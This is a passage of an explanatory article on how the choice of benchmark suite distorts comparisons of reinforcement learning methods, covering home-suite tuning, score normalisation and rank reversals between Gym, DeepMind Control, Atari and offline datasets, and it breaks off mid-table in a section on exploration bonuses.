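# How the choice of benchmark suite distorts comparisons between methods from different labs

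## What does it mean for a benchmark suite to confound a comparison?

A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of tasks with rules for scoring them. Theory seldom settles which of two machine learning methods is better, so researchers run both on a suite and compare the scores. A lab usually develops and adjusts a new method on one suite, called the method's home suite, and then reports that it beats methods developed elsewhere. The report can mislead even if every number in it is accurate, since the method may do well on its home suite partly because the lab shaped it around those tasks.

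Much of the evidence on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a major machine learning conference, and found that 91% of the empirical ones relied on performance evaluation, which compares methods by score.

### The vocabulary

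An agent is the program that learns, and its environment is whatever it acts in: a video game, say, or a simulated robot. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. In an Atari game the reward is normally the change in the score. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over an episode (one play of the game, for instance), usually with later rewards counting for less:

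return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a common choice, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

A baseline is an existing method that researchers compare a new one against. A hyperparameter is a setting they choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the neural network's weights. Tuning means trying different values, and the tuning budget is the number of configurations they try before reporting a score. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, including the network's starting weights and the agent's exploratory moves. The same method scores differently under different seeds, so a careful lab trains it several times, which can take a lot of computing time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer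 and colleagues, 2021) estimates that five runs on each of 50-odd Atari games take more than 1,000 days of GPU time, and finds that 3 to 10 runs per task is the norm.

### The main suites

The Atari suite came first, with *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which connected learning programs to emulated games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. The team, mostly at the University of Alberta, wanted tasks made by an independent party so that they would be free of the experimenter's bias, and commercial games met that condition.

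OpenAI followed in 2016 with a toolkit, described in *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016), that put Atari and many other tasks behind one software interface. Its simulated robots, which ran on the MuJoCo physics engine, became the usual test for continuous control, where actions are quantities such as torques rather than button presses. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the maintained successor, which has eleven MuJoCo tasks.

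DeepMind built a rival suite on the same engine. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, kept the reward at each step between 0 and 1 and fixed episodes at 1,000 steps, so scores run from 0 to 1,000. The two suites share many names, including Hopper, a one-legged robot, but *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) lists several differences between the two Hoppers. DeepMind's has an extra joint, and its episodes continue after the robot falls over, whereas the Gym version's episodes end.

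Procgen, also from OpenAI, has 16 game-like environments in which a program generates the levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) designed it so that researchers could train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (*The NetHack Learning Environment*, 2020), a team partly from Facebook AI Research, did something similar with NetHack, a notoriously hard dungeon game with over 50 randomly generated levels. Because the full game is too large to isolate a single research question, *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) introduced MiniHack, a kit for building smaller tasks out of NetHack's parts.

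In D4RL, from researchers at Berkeley and Google, the agent learns only from recorded data and does not act while it learns. Minari, a newer project, provides a standard format and a public repository for such datasets.

### Methods that grew up with a suite

Several well-known methods were shaped by the suite they were developed on. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned seven Atari games from the screen image. Point scales vary widely between games, so during training the researchers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1. This made it easier to use one learning rate for all seven games, but the agent could not distinguish a large reward from a small one. The network also has a separate output for each possible action. This suits a joystick with at most 18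 distinct inputs but is impractical for a robot arm, where seven joints with three settings each already make 2,187 combinations.

Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) adapted DQN's ideas to continuous actions in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* and called the result DDPG. They tested it on their own set of physics tasks, most of them built in MuJoCo. The agent explored using random noise that drifts gradually, because bodies with inertia respond better to it. For a car-racing game, they kept the same network and hyperparameters but had to change the noise.

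Methods also influenced benchmarks. Three of DDPG's authors (Lillicrap, Erez and Tassa) later worked on the DeepMind Control Suite. Tassa and colleagues ran several learning agents, including DDPG, on every candidate task, and included a task in the benchmarking set only if at least one agent could solve it. The rule is sensible, because a task that no agent can solve doesn't help rank them, but it means that existing methods helped determine the tasks on which later methods would be compared with them.

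Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that moving a method beyond its first benchmark can take significant engineering and tuning. They give DQN with Atari and DDPG with MuJoCo as typical pairings of method and benchmark. In their comparison of two later methods, Rainbow for Atari and TD3 for MuJoCo, the learning rates differ by a factor of 16. Rainbow updates its target network, a slow-moving copy that steadies learning, every 8,000 steps, while TD3's effective interval is 200.

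DQN, however, used one architecture and one set of core hyperparameters for all its games. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this made the result more convincing than success on a single hand-designed task. It protects against tuning to one game, but does little to prevent tuning to Atari as a whole.

### Splitting a gain into its parts

A confound is a factor that varies together with the method under test, so its effect can be mistaken for the method's. If a new drug goes only to patients at the better of two hospitals, nobody can tell from the recovery rates how much the drug helped.

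Within one paper, both methods face the same tasks, so the suite itself does not vary between them. The confound is each method's relation to the suite. In paper after paper, the new method's developers choose the suite and the baseline's developers do not, which can give the new method an advantage.

It helps to write the observed gap between two methods on a suite as a sum:

gap on suite s = average effect + interaction with s + tuning difference + implementation difference + noise

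The average effect is the new method's mean advantage over all the suites of interest. The interaction is its advantage on suite s minus that mean, so the interactions average to zero across the suites. A tuning difference arises when one method has had a larger tuning budget than the other. Implementation differences are choices in the code that are not part of the method as described, such as how rewards are scaled. Noise is the variation in results caused by random seeds.

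In this example with invented numbers, one lab develops method X on suite A and another develops method Y on suite B. Both suites are scored out of 100. For simplicity, the example assumes that tuning and code are equal and that enough seeds are run to make the noise negligible.

| Invented scores | Suite A (home of X) | Suite B (home of Y) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 80 | 50 | 65 |
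| Method Y | 60 | 65 | 62.5 |
| X minus Y | +20 | −15 | +2.5 |

Averaged over the two suites, X leads by 2.5 points. The interaction between method and suite is half the distance between the two gaps, (20 + 15) / 2 = 17.5 points, which is added to X's average lead on suite A and subtracted from it on suite B. Both labs therefore report their results truthfully, but 17.5 points of the first lab's 20-point win are specific to suite A, and the second lab's 15-point win is for a method that is slightly worse on average.

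The interaction is not an error, since someone who only needs to solve tasks like those in A should choose X and expect the full 20 points. But few researchers want an agent just for its Atari scores. Voelcker and colleagues describe the games as a proxy for some harder problem of real interest. The interaction becomes a confound when a reader assumes the 20 points will carry over to that problem.

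Real comparisons rarely meet the example's assumptions. When Cobbe and colleagues compared Rainbow on Procgen with PPO, a widely used method by one of their co-authors, Rainbow struggled to learn anything non-trivial with its default hyperparameters. They suspected that the variety of levels made its updates too erratic, so they averaged the updates over eight parallel workers, and Rainbow improved greatly. PPO was still more consistent, but Rainbow did significantly better in several environments. If the team had stopped at the defaults, they could have published a large gap in PPO's favour, much of it caused by the settings and the code.

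### Putting scores on one scale

The averages in the example assume that a point on A is worth as much as a point on B. Raw scores give no such assurance. According to *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021), authors rarely normalised scores on the early MuJoCo tasks, whose scales differ, and this was one motive for DeepMind's 0-to-1,000 design. The usual remedy is to choose a low and a high reference point for each task and rescale:

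normalised score = (score − low) / (high − low)

Atari scores are commonly normalized so that a random agent gets 0 and an average human player gets 1. If random play earns 200 points in a game and the human earns 1,200, an agent with 700 points gets 0.5. Lillicrap and colleagues also set random play at 0, but they set 1 at the score of a planning program with full knowledge of the physics.

The choice of reference points can greatly change normalised scores. Bellemare and colleagues tried dividing by the random agent's score alone. In Freeway, where random play earns almost nothing, this turned ordinary scores of 10 to 20 into thousands, while in Asteroids no learning agent got above 1. In the two-lab example, reference points that stretched suite B's scale by half would increase Y's lead there to 22.5 points, and Y would then lead on average by 1.25. Stretching a suite's scale amounts to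 giving that suite more weight. Jordan and colleagues warn that an algorithm may rank first merely because the weighting suits it. With the scores in the table, X leads on average only if suite A carries more than three-sevenths of the weight. An "average effect" is therefore always an average over a chosen set of suites, on a chosen scale.

Researchers also need to condense many scores into one. The plain mean is sensitive to outliers, and the median ignores a great deal: an agent could score zero on nearly half the tasks without moving it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the lowest and the highest quarter of all runs on all tasks and averages the rest. With K scores in ascending order, and K divisible by four,

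IQM = (2/K) × (sum of the scores from position K/4 + 1 to position 3K/4)

For the eight invented scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0, the interquartile mean (IQM) is the mean of the middle four, 0.55. The plain mean is 1.55, higher than seven of the eight scores. When the number of scores is not divisible by four, the scores at the edges of the middle half get partial weight. For three runs, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives the middle score full weight and the outer two a quarter each, then divides by 1.5. The IQM has since become common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), for example, uses it as its main metric on Atari. Jordan and colleagues prefer the mean for their purposes, arguing that anyone who wants a method to work reliably on every problem should not discard its worst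 results.

To compare whole rankings there is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of methods and count the pairs that two suites put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D). For n methods without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose one suite ranks four methods P, Q, R, S and another ranks them Q, P, R, S. The suites agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give a τ of 1, and fully reversed rankings give −1. Suites A and B rank X and Y in opposite orders, so τ for that single pair is −1.

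### Why the interaction stays out of sight

A reader who has only the first lab's paper knows that the gap on suite A is 20. Even with equal tuning, equal code and no noise, this gives one equation with two unknowns: average effect + interaction = 20. The average effect could be 20 with no interaction, 2.5 with an interaction of 17.5, or −10 with an interaction of 30, in which case X is the worse method overall. Running more seeds only makes the estimate of 20 more precise, so its confidence interval can be narrow and correct while the average effect remains unknown. Separating the two terms requires scores for the same two methods on a second suite, and published rankings do change when researchers collect such scores.

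The builders of the early suites knew that an algorithm could also overfit to its test problems through parameter tuning. Brockman and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning had no hidden test set of the kind common elsewhere in machine learning, and they asked users to publish their code and settings so that others could judge. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and then tested them on fifty others. One method, DISCO, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the tuning games but much worse on the rest. In Asterix, a tuning game, it scored 755 points against 860 to 987 for the other four learning methods. In Zaxxon, which was not used for tuning, it scored 70 against 304 to 3,365. Results from the five tuning games alone would have concealed the drop. However, all fifty-five were Atari games with the same screen and joystick, so the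 design could not reveal whether a method was overfitted to Atari games in general.

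## Does the best method change when the benchmark suite changes?

The best method often changes with the suite, even when the suites look nearly interchangeable. The two Hoppers, for example, look like the same task on the same physics engine, so a method that masters one should manage the other.

### One robot in two suites

Voelcker and colleagues ran four methods on DeepMind's version of Hopper. The inventors of all four had tested them on the Gym version. The comparison was neutral because Voelcker's team had invented none of the methods.

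Three of the methods learn from reward. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns directly from experience which actions lead to high reward, and it explores by choosing actions partly at random. Model-based policy optimization (MBPO) adds a learned model of the environment to SAC. The model is a set of neural networks that predict the next state and the reward, and MBPO trains the agent mostly on experience that the model generates. Aligned Latent Models (ALM) also learns a model, but one that works on a compressed representation of what the robot senses.

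Besides the extra joint and the episodes that continue after a fall, DeepMind's version has a different reward. The Gym Hopper earns a bonus for staying upright and another for moving forward, minus a small penalty for large torques. DeepMind's version uses that suite's usual 0-to-1 reward and gives a fallen Hopper nothing. An untrained agent spends most of its time on the floor, so it receives reward less often in DeepMind's version.

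The team trained each version of each method with 30 seeds, where 3 to 10 is the norm, and kept the hyperparameters from the original papers or the standard code. On Gym, MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC. On DeepMind Control, SAC struggled but learned something, while MBPO and ALM earned no reward, and moderate tuning did not help. With that many seeds, luck is not a plausible explanation. A reader who saw only the Gym results would conclude that a learned model is at worst harmless, when on DeepMind Control it looks ruinous.

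The rule that ends a Gym episode at a fall is an obvious possible cause, so the team also ran the Gym Hopper with that rule switched off. MBPO did badly, but SAC and ALM got about the same returns as before. Termination may therefore explain part of MBPO's poor results, but it can't explain ALM's zero. Nobody tested the joint or the reward separately in the same way, so the experiment shows the reversal but not its cause. It also doesn't show that model-based methods in general fail on DeepMind's Hopper, since TD-MPC2, which also learns a model, does well there.

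The remaining method, DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), ignores the task's reward. It learns a set of behaviours, called skills, and is rewarded when a second network, the discriminator, can tell them apart. The original paper reported a variety of dynamic movements on the Gym Hopper. Voelcker and colleagues trained 20 skills on DeepMind's Hopper and show eight of them. In almost all, the robot moves into a pose within the first 50 to 100 steps and then holds it. They argue that static poses are easy to tell apart, and that Gym's rule of ending an episode when the robot falls had pushed the method towards movement. This is plausible, but their evidence is a set of pictures from one run, and they report no DIAYN run on Gym with termination removed, which would have tested the idea.

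Voelcker and colleagues argue that this result matters even though the two Hoppers have different numbers of joints. The Hopper, like the Atari games, is only a proxy, and they consider it a poor one if changing one joint and the reward changes which method does better. They also point out that ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image recognition, is more reliable in this respect because its ranking of methods has held up.

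### A flaw that Gym concealed

In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) extended the test from one robot to six Gym tasks and fifteen DeepMind Control tasks, with six seeds per task. MBPO without its synthetic data is SAC, so they could switch the data on and off while keeping every other setting fixed. They did the same with ALM. The synthetic data helped on Gym but hurt on most DeepMind Control tasks, and on six of those fifteen tasks MBPO never outperformed an untrained policy.

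MBPO had about 1,000 citations by then, yet the pair found only two studies that had tried it on DeepMind Control. Part of the reason is the computing time required. They estimate that the experiments for one of their graphs would have taken more than 100 GPU-days with the original code. They wrote a faster version that needed about four.

To find the cause, the researchers varied the share of synthetic data in training, and returns fell as the share rose. On one task, in which a humanoid has to stand, even a small share severely reduced returns. Tuning the model's size, learning rate and training schedule did not help. They then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, so that every prediction was correct, but MBPO still failed to beat SAC consistently on four of six tasks. They concluded that the gap was fundamental.

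A year later, in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, the same pair, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), traced much of the failure to two choices in how MBPO trains its model. The first is that the model predicts the state and the reward together and minimises one combined error, so if the two have very different scales, it may not learn to predict the reward well. On the humanoid task it predicted rewards close to zero in situations where the true reward was high. Since most of the agent's training data came from the model, the agent learned to expect almost no reward whatever it did. The second is that the model predicts the change in the state instead of the next state itself, which made its predictions very uncertain on this task.

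Rescaling the outputs and directly predicting the next state fixed most of the problem, though neither change was enough alone. The repaired MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where the original had failed, and it kept its strong results on Gym. The later paper counts seven such failures, while the earlier one counts six. The repaired version still lost on DeepMind's two Hopper tasks. Two later methods that other researchers had built on MBPO had the same faults, and the same repair helped them.

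In the terms of the two-lab example, MBPO had a large interaction with the suite, and much of it came from an ordinary defect that the Gym tasks happened not to trigger. The repair also has a home suite, since the pair developed it on a DeepMind task and report it mainly on tasks they picked because MBPO failed there. MBPO kept its Gym performance after the repair, which is better evidence for it than the results on those tasks.

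### Four suites and four leaders

Fujimoto and colleagues, at Meta, compared more methods on more suites. Their 118 environments were five Gym locomotion tasks, 57 Atari games, and 28 DeepMind Control tasks that they ran twice, once with a vector of the robot's own measurements as input and once with camera images. They were introducing MR.Q, a method that learns to predict the environment only to build a useful internal representation. It never plans with those predictions or trains on synthetic data. MR.Q used the same hyperparameters in all 118 environments.

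The baselines included TD7, a successor to TD3 from the same first author; TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, two methods that learn a model and are meant to be general; and DrQ-v2, which is specialised for control from images. The team ran ten seeds of MR.Q in every environment. The table gives mean scores, with a dash where the study has no result.

| Method | Gym (TD3 = 1) | DeepMind Control, vector (maximum 1,000) | DeepMind Control, images (maximum 1,000) | Atari (human = 1) |
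|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD7 | 1.57 | 566 | – | – |
| TD-MPC2 | 1.04 | 783 | 492 | – |
| DrQ-v2 | – | – | 510 | – |
| DreamerV3 | 0.76 | 530 | 463 | 3.74 |
| Rainbow | – | – | – | 1.08 |
| DQN | – | – | – | 0.25 |
| PPO | 0.45 | 254 | 110 | −0.09 |
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 835 | 602 | 2.54 |

Without MR.Q, each column has a different leader. DrQ-v2's lead on images is within the noise, since its 95% confidence interval (497 to 523) overlaps TD-MPC2's (471 to 512). The reversal between TD7 and TD-MPC2 is larger than the noise. TD7 leads on Gym, where its interval is 1.54 to 1.60 and TD-MPC2's is 0.90 to 1.16. TD-MPC2 leads by 217 points on DeepMind Control with vector input, where the intervals are also far apart. This reversal doesn't depend on how the suites are scaled, because multiplying all the scores on a suite by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

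DreamerV3 has the most uneven record. It gets the highest Atari score, scores about a quarter lower than TD3 on Gym, and learns nothing on some DeepMind tasks. It scores 1 out of 1,000 at making a humanoid walk, while TD-MPC2 scores 754.

Fujimoto and colleagues describe "a striking lack of positive transfer between benchmarks". That description fits first place better than it fits the ranking as a whole. Of the four baselines run on both Gym and vector-input DeepMind Control, only the top two change places, for a Kendall's tau of 0.67. Rankings on single tasks can disagree far more, and the Hopper is again the example. On Gym's version the order is TD7, PPO, MR.Q, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2. On DeepMind's hopping task it is TD-MPC2, MR.Q, DreamerV3, TD7, PPO. Eight of the ten pairs flip, for a tau of −0.6. Several of the Gym scores are too close to separate, but TD7 beats TD-MPC2 by 3,511 to 2,081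 on Gym's Hopper and loses by 425 to 87 on DeepMind's, and the intervals don't overlap in either case. These results come from a different lab than those of Voelcker and colleagues and cover different methods.

This comparison still comes from the team that developed MR.Q. They chose the suites, developed MR.Q on them, and ran the baselines at default settings, so the bottom row deserves more suspicion than the rest. They had less reason to favour one baseline over another, although TD7 is partly their own work.

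Default settings also come from a method's home suite. TD7 ran on DeepMind Control with the settings suggested for Gym, and DreamerV3 ran on Gym with its settings for DeepMind Control. When either method does worse on the unfamiliar suite, the drop combines a real interaction between method and suite with the effect of settings tuned for a different suite, and the study can't separate the two. PPO's Atari average is slightly worse than random play, which seems to reflect unsuitable settings more than PPO's ability. The study also has no Atari results for TD7 or TD-MPC2, so the only baselines DreamerV3 beats there are DQN, Rainbow and PPO. The comparison with MR.Q is more informative. DreamerV3 beats MR.Q on Atari, where it uses 40 times as many parameters, but loses to it on the other three suites.

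The later paper *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (Acharjee and Ravindran, 2026) can't count as a second measurement, although it also reports that success on one suite fails to carry over to the next. It compares a new method, ULD, with much the same baselines, but its Gym table matches the MR.Q table digit for digit. Even ULD's means and confidence limits are exactly those reported for MR.Q, and nearly all of the Atari table matches too. Fresh training runs would not produce the same figures. The Hopper study and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil provide better support for a split between Gym and DeepMind Control.

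### How a home suite shapes a method

The MR.Q paper also shows how a method can come to fit one suite without anyone intending it. The team altered one component at a time and reran everything with five seeds. Two of the alterations simplified the method. The first changed how MR.Q predicts the reward. It normally sorts the reward into 65 bins, which copes well with rewards of very different sizes, but the simpler version predicts a single number and minimises the squared error. The second had MR.Q learn to predict one step ahead instead of five. The table shows the change in the average normalised score, with DeepMind Control points divided by 1,000.

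| Alteration to MR.Q | Gym | DeepMind Control, vector | DeepMind Control, images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error for the reward | +0.10 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.79 |
| One-step prediction | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.33 |

The Gym gains are small, and the interval for the squared-error version (−0.02 to 0.19) includes zero. Even so, a lab that worked only on Gym would have had good reason to adopt both alterations, because they simplify the code and, if anything, raise the scores. It would not have seen the damage on Atari. Developing a method involves dozens of small decisions like these, and when a lab bases each one on results from the same suite, it ends up with a method suited to that suite, even if every decision was sensible given the evidence available.

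Gym and vector-input DeepMind Control also give slightly different results for the squared-error version. A lab could check decisions like these on a second suite of simulated robots, but on this evidence, that would give much less warning of a problem than testing on Atari.

### Changing only the selection of tasks

The suites discussed so far differ in their robots, rewards, inputs and customary settings all at once. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) kept the pool of tasks fixed and varied only which tasks counted in the comparison. They study offline policy learning, which uses only recorded data, as in D4RL. The methods include offline reinforcement learning, which uses the recorded rewards to search for a good policy, and imitation learning, which copies the recorded behaviour.

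The team, from the University of Washington and Microsoft, trained 162,864 policies with ten existing methods on 114 datasets, half from continuous control and half from Atari. This took nearly a million GPU-hours. They tried about 200 hyperparameter configurations for most pairs of method and dataset, so a poorly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain a change of winner. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the average recorded episode gets 1.

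On all 57 continuous-control datasets together, the winner is ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions instead of one action at a time. The team then drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes, 8,000 in all, and checked how often another method came first. They counted a change of winner only if two measures agreed on it. One was the IQM. The other was the optimality gap, the average shortfall from a score of 1:

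optimality gap = average of max(1 − score, 0)

| Datasets in the subset | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsets with a different winner | 24.7% | 23.8% | 20.8% | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the rate is about 10%. Published evaluations often use fewer. By the team's count, the paper that introduced Decision Transformer (DT), one of the ten methods, used 12 combinations of environment and dataset for continuous control.

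Some of the 8,000 subsets also clearly favour particular methods. ACT wins by a margin on one subset of 12 datasets, DT on one of 10, and BCQ on another of 12. (DT predicts the next action from the episode so far and a target return, while BCQ is an offline reinforcement learning method that keeps to actions resembling the recorded ones.) The inventors of any of the three could have published a truthful table of reasonable size with their own method ranked first. A search through thousands of subsets will turn up extreme cases, so this shows what selective reporting could achieve but isn't evidence that anyone has done it. Dehghani and colleagues named the wider problem in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), arguing that a method can appear superior for reasons other than its merits and that a different choice of tasks may be enough to reorder the methods.

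The percentages in the table are probably too low for labs that use separate suites. Each subset is compared with the full collection that contains it, and this overlap makes their results agree more. Builders of real suites also tend to collect tasks of one kind instead of drawing them at random, and in JumpStart the best method differs between such groups of tasks. ACT leads on the AntMaze and Kitchen collections, BCQ on PointMaze, and DT on Adroit. IQL, another offline reinforcement learning method, has the highest IQM on the MuJoCo tasks.

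The ranking of methods also depends on what produced the recordings. Omi and colleagues sorted the 57 datasets by source: people (7 datasets), scripted controllers (8), agents trained by reinforcement learning (32), a mix of such agents and planning programs (6), or policies that imitate other behaviour (4). They ranked the methods within each group and compared the rankings. Kendall's tau between two groups ranged from −0.16 to 0.60 on the optimality gap, with an average of 0.16. On the IQM, the average was 0.17.

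Those averages are low, but when the team formed random groups of the same sizes, the average tau was still only about 0.26. Much of the disagreement would therefore have appeared however they had divided the datasets, because most of the groups are small and the tasks vary so much. The source of the data adds somewhat to the disagreement. For anyone reading a paper with six or eight datasets, the result for random groups may be more worrying than the effect of source.

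CQL (conservative Q-learning), which deliberately makes low estimates of what untried actions are worth, changes rank most noticeably between continuous control and Atari. It comes last of ten methods on continuous control and third on Atari. Only five of the ten ran on Atari, and among those five CQL rises only from last to third. The team suspected a bug, so they ran CQL's original code on their continuous-control datasets, excluding PointMaze, and it performed about as well as their own tuned version. BCQ drops from first on PointMaze to last on Atari. The best method on Atari is a very simple one that copies only the better recorded episodes.

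### Near-ties and specialists

A change of winner can be trivial. If two methods are equally good, each will come first about half the time, so the winner will change often even though it doesn't matter which one you pick. Omi and colleagues note that the strongest methods often have similar overall scores, so near-ties must account for some of their 15 to 25%. Kendall's tau has the same weakness because it counts every swap in rank equally, whether the difference in scores is tiny or large.

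In another experiment in the same paper, the team trained a program to recommend three methods for a dataset from its observable features, such as how long the episodes are and what produced the recordings. For comparison, they also tried always recommending the three methods with the best average on other datasets. Someone who tried all three of these fixed recommendations and kept the best would score on average 0.091 below the true best method, on the scale where random play is 0 and the recorded behaviour is 1. This loss from ignoring the interaction entirely is noticeable but not severe. However, the figure assumes three attempts and thorough tuning, while readers of a paper that names one winner get only one attempt.

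Near-ties can't explain the larger reversals. MBPO and ALM match or beat SAC on one suite's Hopper task and score nothing on the other's. TD7 and TD-MPC2 swap ranks between the suites, and their intervals are far apart on both. A reversal is worth taking seriously when the gap between two methods changes sign and is larger than its uncertainty on each suite. Many of the swaps in JumpStart's random subsets would probably not meet both conditions.

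Another reply is that it is legitimate for a method to specialize in one kind of task. Omi and colleagues' results partly support this. On families of environments it had not seen, their recommender cut the average loss from 0.091 to 0.030, and its three suggestions included the true winner for 63% of datasets, against 47% for the fixed list. Part of the interaction between method and task is therefore predictable, and labs could state which kinds of task their method suits. The simpler versions of MR.Q may offer such a trade-off. Squared error greatly reduces performance on Atari, but a team that only controls robots like those in Gym could reasonably choose it.

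Fixing the design choices that made MBPO fail on DeepMind Control left its Gym results intact, so those choices had not helped it on Gym. On Gym alone, a method specialized for Gym and a method with a hidden defect can look exactly the same, because both score well. MBPO came out in 2019, and the explanation of its failures appeared in 2025.

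## Do exploration methods work outside the games they were tuned on?

For several years, researchers tuned new exploration methods on a single Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, and reported results on it and a few similar games. The methods did improve scores on Montezuma's Revenge, but across the rest of the Atari suite they mostly gave no improvement or lowered scores.

### How an exploration bonus works

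An agent can learn only from rewards it has come across. The simplest way to find new ones is ε-greedy exploration. At each step, the agent takes a random action with probability ε, and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. This works well in a game that gives points every few seconds, because random button presses soon score some. It works badly when the reward is sparse and comes only after a long sequence of correct moves. With four possible actions, an agent that acts entirely at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a particular sequence of ten right.

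An exploration bonus is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent then trains on

r = e + βi

where e is the game's own reward, i is the bonus and β sets how much the bonus counts. Methods differ in how they compute i, and therefore in what they treat as unfamiliar.

The oldest approach is to count visits. In a small maze the agent can record how many times it has been in each state, N, and receive a bonus of 1/√N. In an Atari game it hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice, so the counts are useless. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with pseudo-counts. They trained a density model, which estimates how probable a screen is, given the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability that the model assigns to a screen, and ρ′ the probability it assigns after training on that screen once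 more. If the model simply counted, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens. Solving the two equations for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

and the bonus is again 1/√N (in practice with a small constant added to N). Suppose one more look at a screen raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.03. The pseudo-count is then 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01, or about 1.9, and the bonus is 0.72. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196 and the bonus is 0.07. The agent thus earns more for screens that still change the model a lot.

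The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which Pathak and colleagues proposed in 2017, pays for surprise. One network, φ, compresses each screen into a short list of numbers. A second network has to work out from two successive lists which action the agent took, and this trains φ to keep only what the agent's actions influence. A third network predicts the next list from the current one and the action. The bonus is its squared error:

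i = ‖predicted φ(next state) − φ(next state)‖²

Random Network Distillation (RND) also pays for prediction errors, but it does not predict the future. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a network f whose weights are random and never change. They train a second network, f̂, to reproduce f's output on the screens that the agent visits, and the bonus is

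i = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The output of f has no meaning in itself, but f̂ copies it well on screens like those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, and this difference is what matters.

### How one game became the showcase

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms full of traps, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. Early deep learning agents averaged close to zero points. In 2016 the pseudo-count agent learned to pass through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames. Bellemare and colleagues called this "a strong indicator of the usefulness of pseudo-counts for exploration".

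"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" tested its exploration bonus beyond Montezuma's Revenge by adding it to A3C, a second learning algorithm, and running it on 60 Atari games. Plain A3C failed to beat random play by at least 50% on 15 of them, and A3C with the bonus failed on 10. The paper also sorted the games by difficulty and listed seven with sparse rewards that are hard to explore: Montezuma's Revenge, Freeway, Gravitar, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. Tuning a new bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and testing it on the rest of this list then became standard practice.

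A team mostly at OpenAI introduced RND two years later. It averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, where the average human scores 4,753. According to Burda and colleagues, no earlier method had beaten the human average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. One of their runs visited all 24 rooms and finished the first level with 17,500 points.

The difference in scores between the two papers doesn't show that bonuses improved, because several other changes could each have raised the score. The 2016 record came from a variant of DQN after 100 million frames, while the RND agent used PPO and trained for 1.97 billion frames on 128 copies of the game at once. Burda and colleagues also raised the discount factor for the game's own reward from 0.99 to 0.999, which greatly improved performance. At 0.999, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 90% of its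 value, which matters in a game with such long gaps between rewards.

### One agent for every bonus

Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues at Google and the Mila institute in Montreal isolated the effect of the exploration bonus by giving every method the same agent, Rainbow, and the same 200 million frames of training (*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, 2019). They ran five seeds per game, kept Rainbow's own settings fixed, and tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, as was standard. They later covered all 60 games in a longer version, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), which had appeared at the ICLR conference in 2020.

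This comparison was not quite neutral, because Bellemare, who led the work on pseudo-counts, co-wrote the study. However, its results for pseudo-counts are mixed, and some are very bad.

The table gives average scores after 200 million frames. CTS is the density model that Bellemare used in 2016. NoisyNets explores by adding noise to the network's weights instead of using a bonus. The first seven games are hard to explore, and the last four are easy.

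| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts (CTS) | ICM | RND | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
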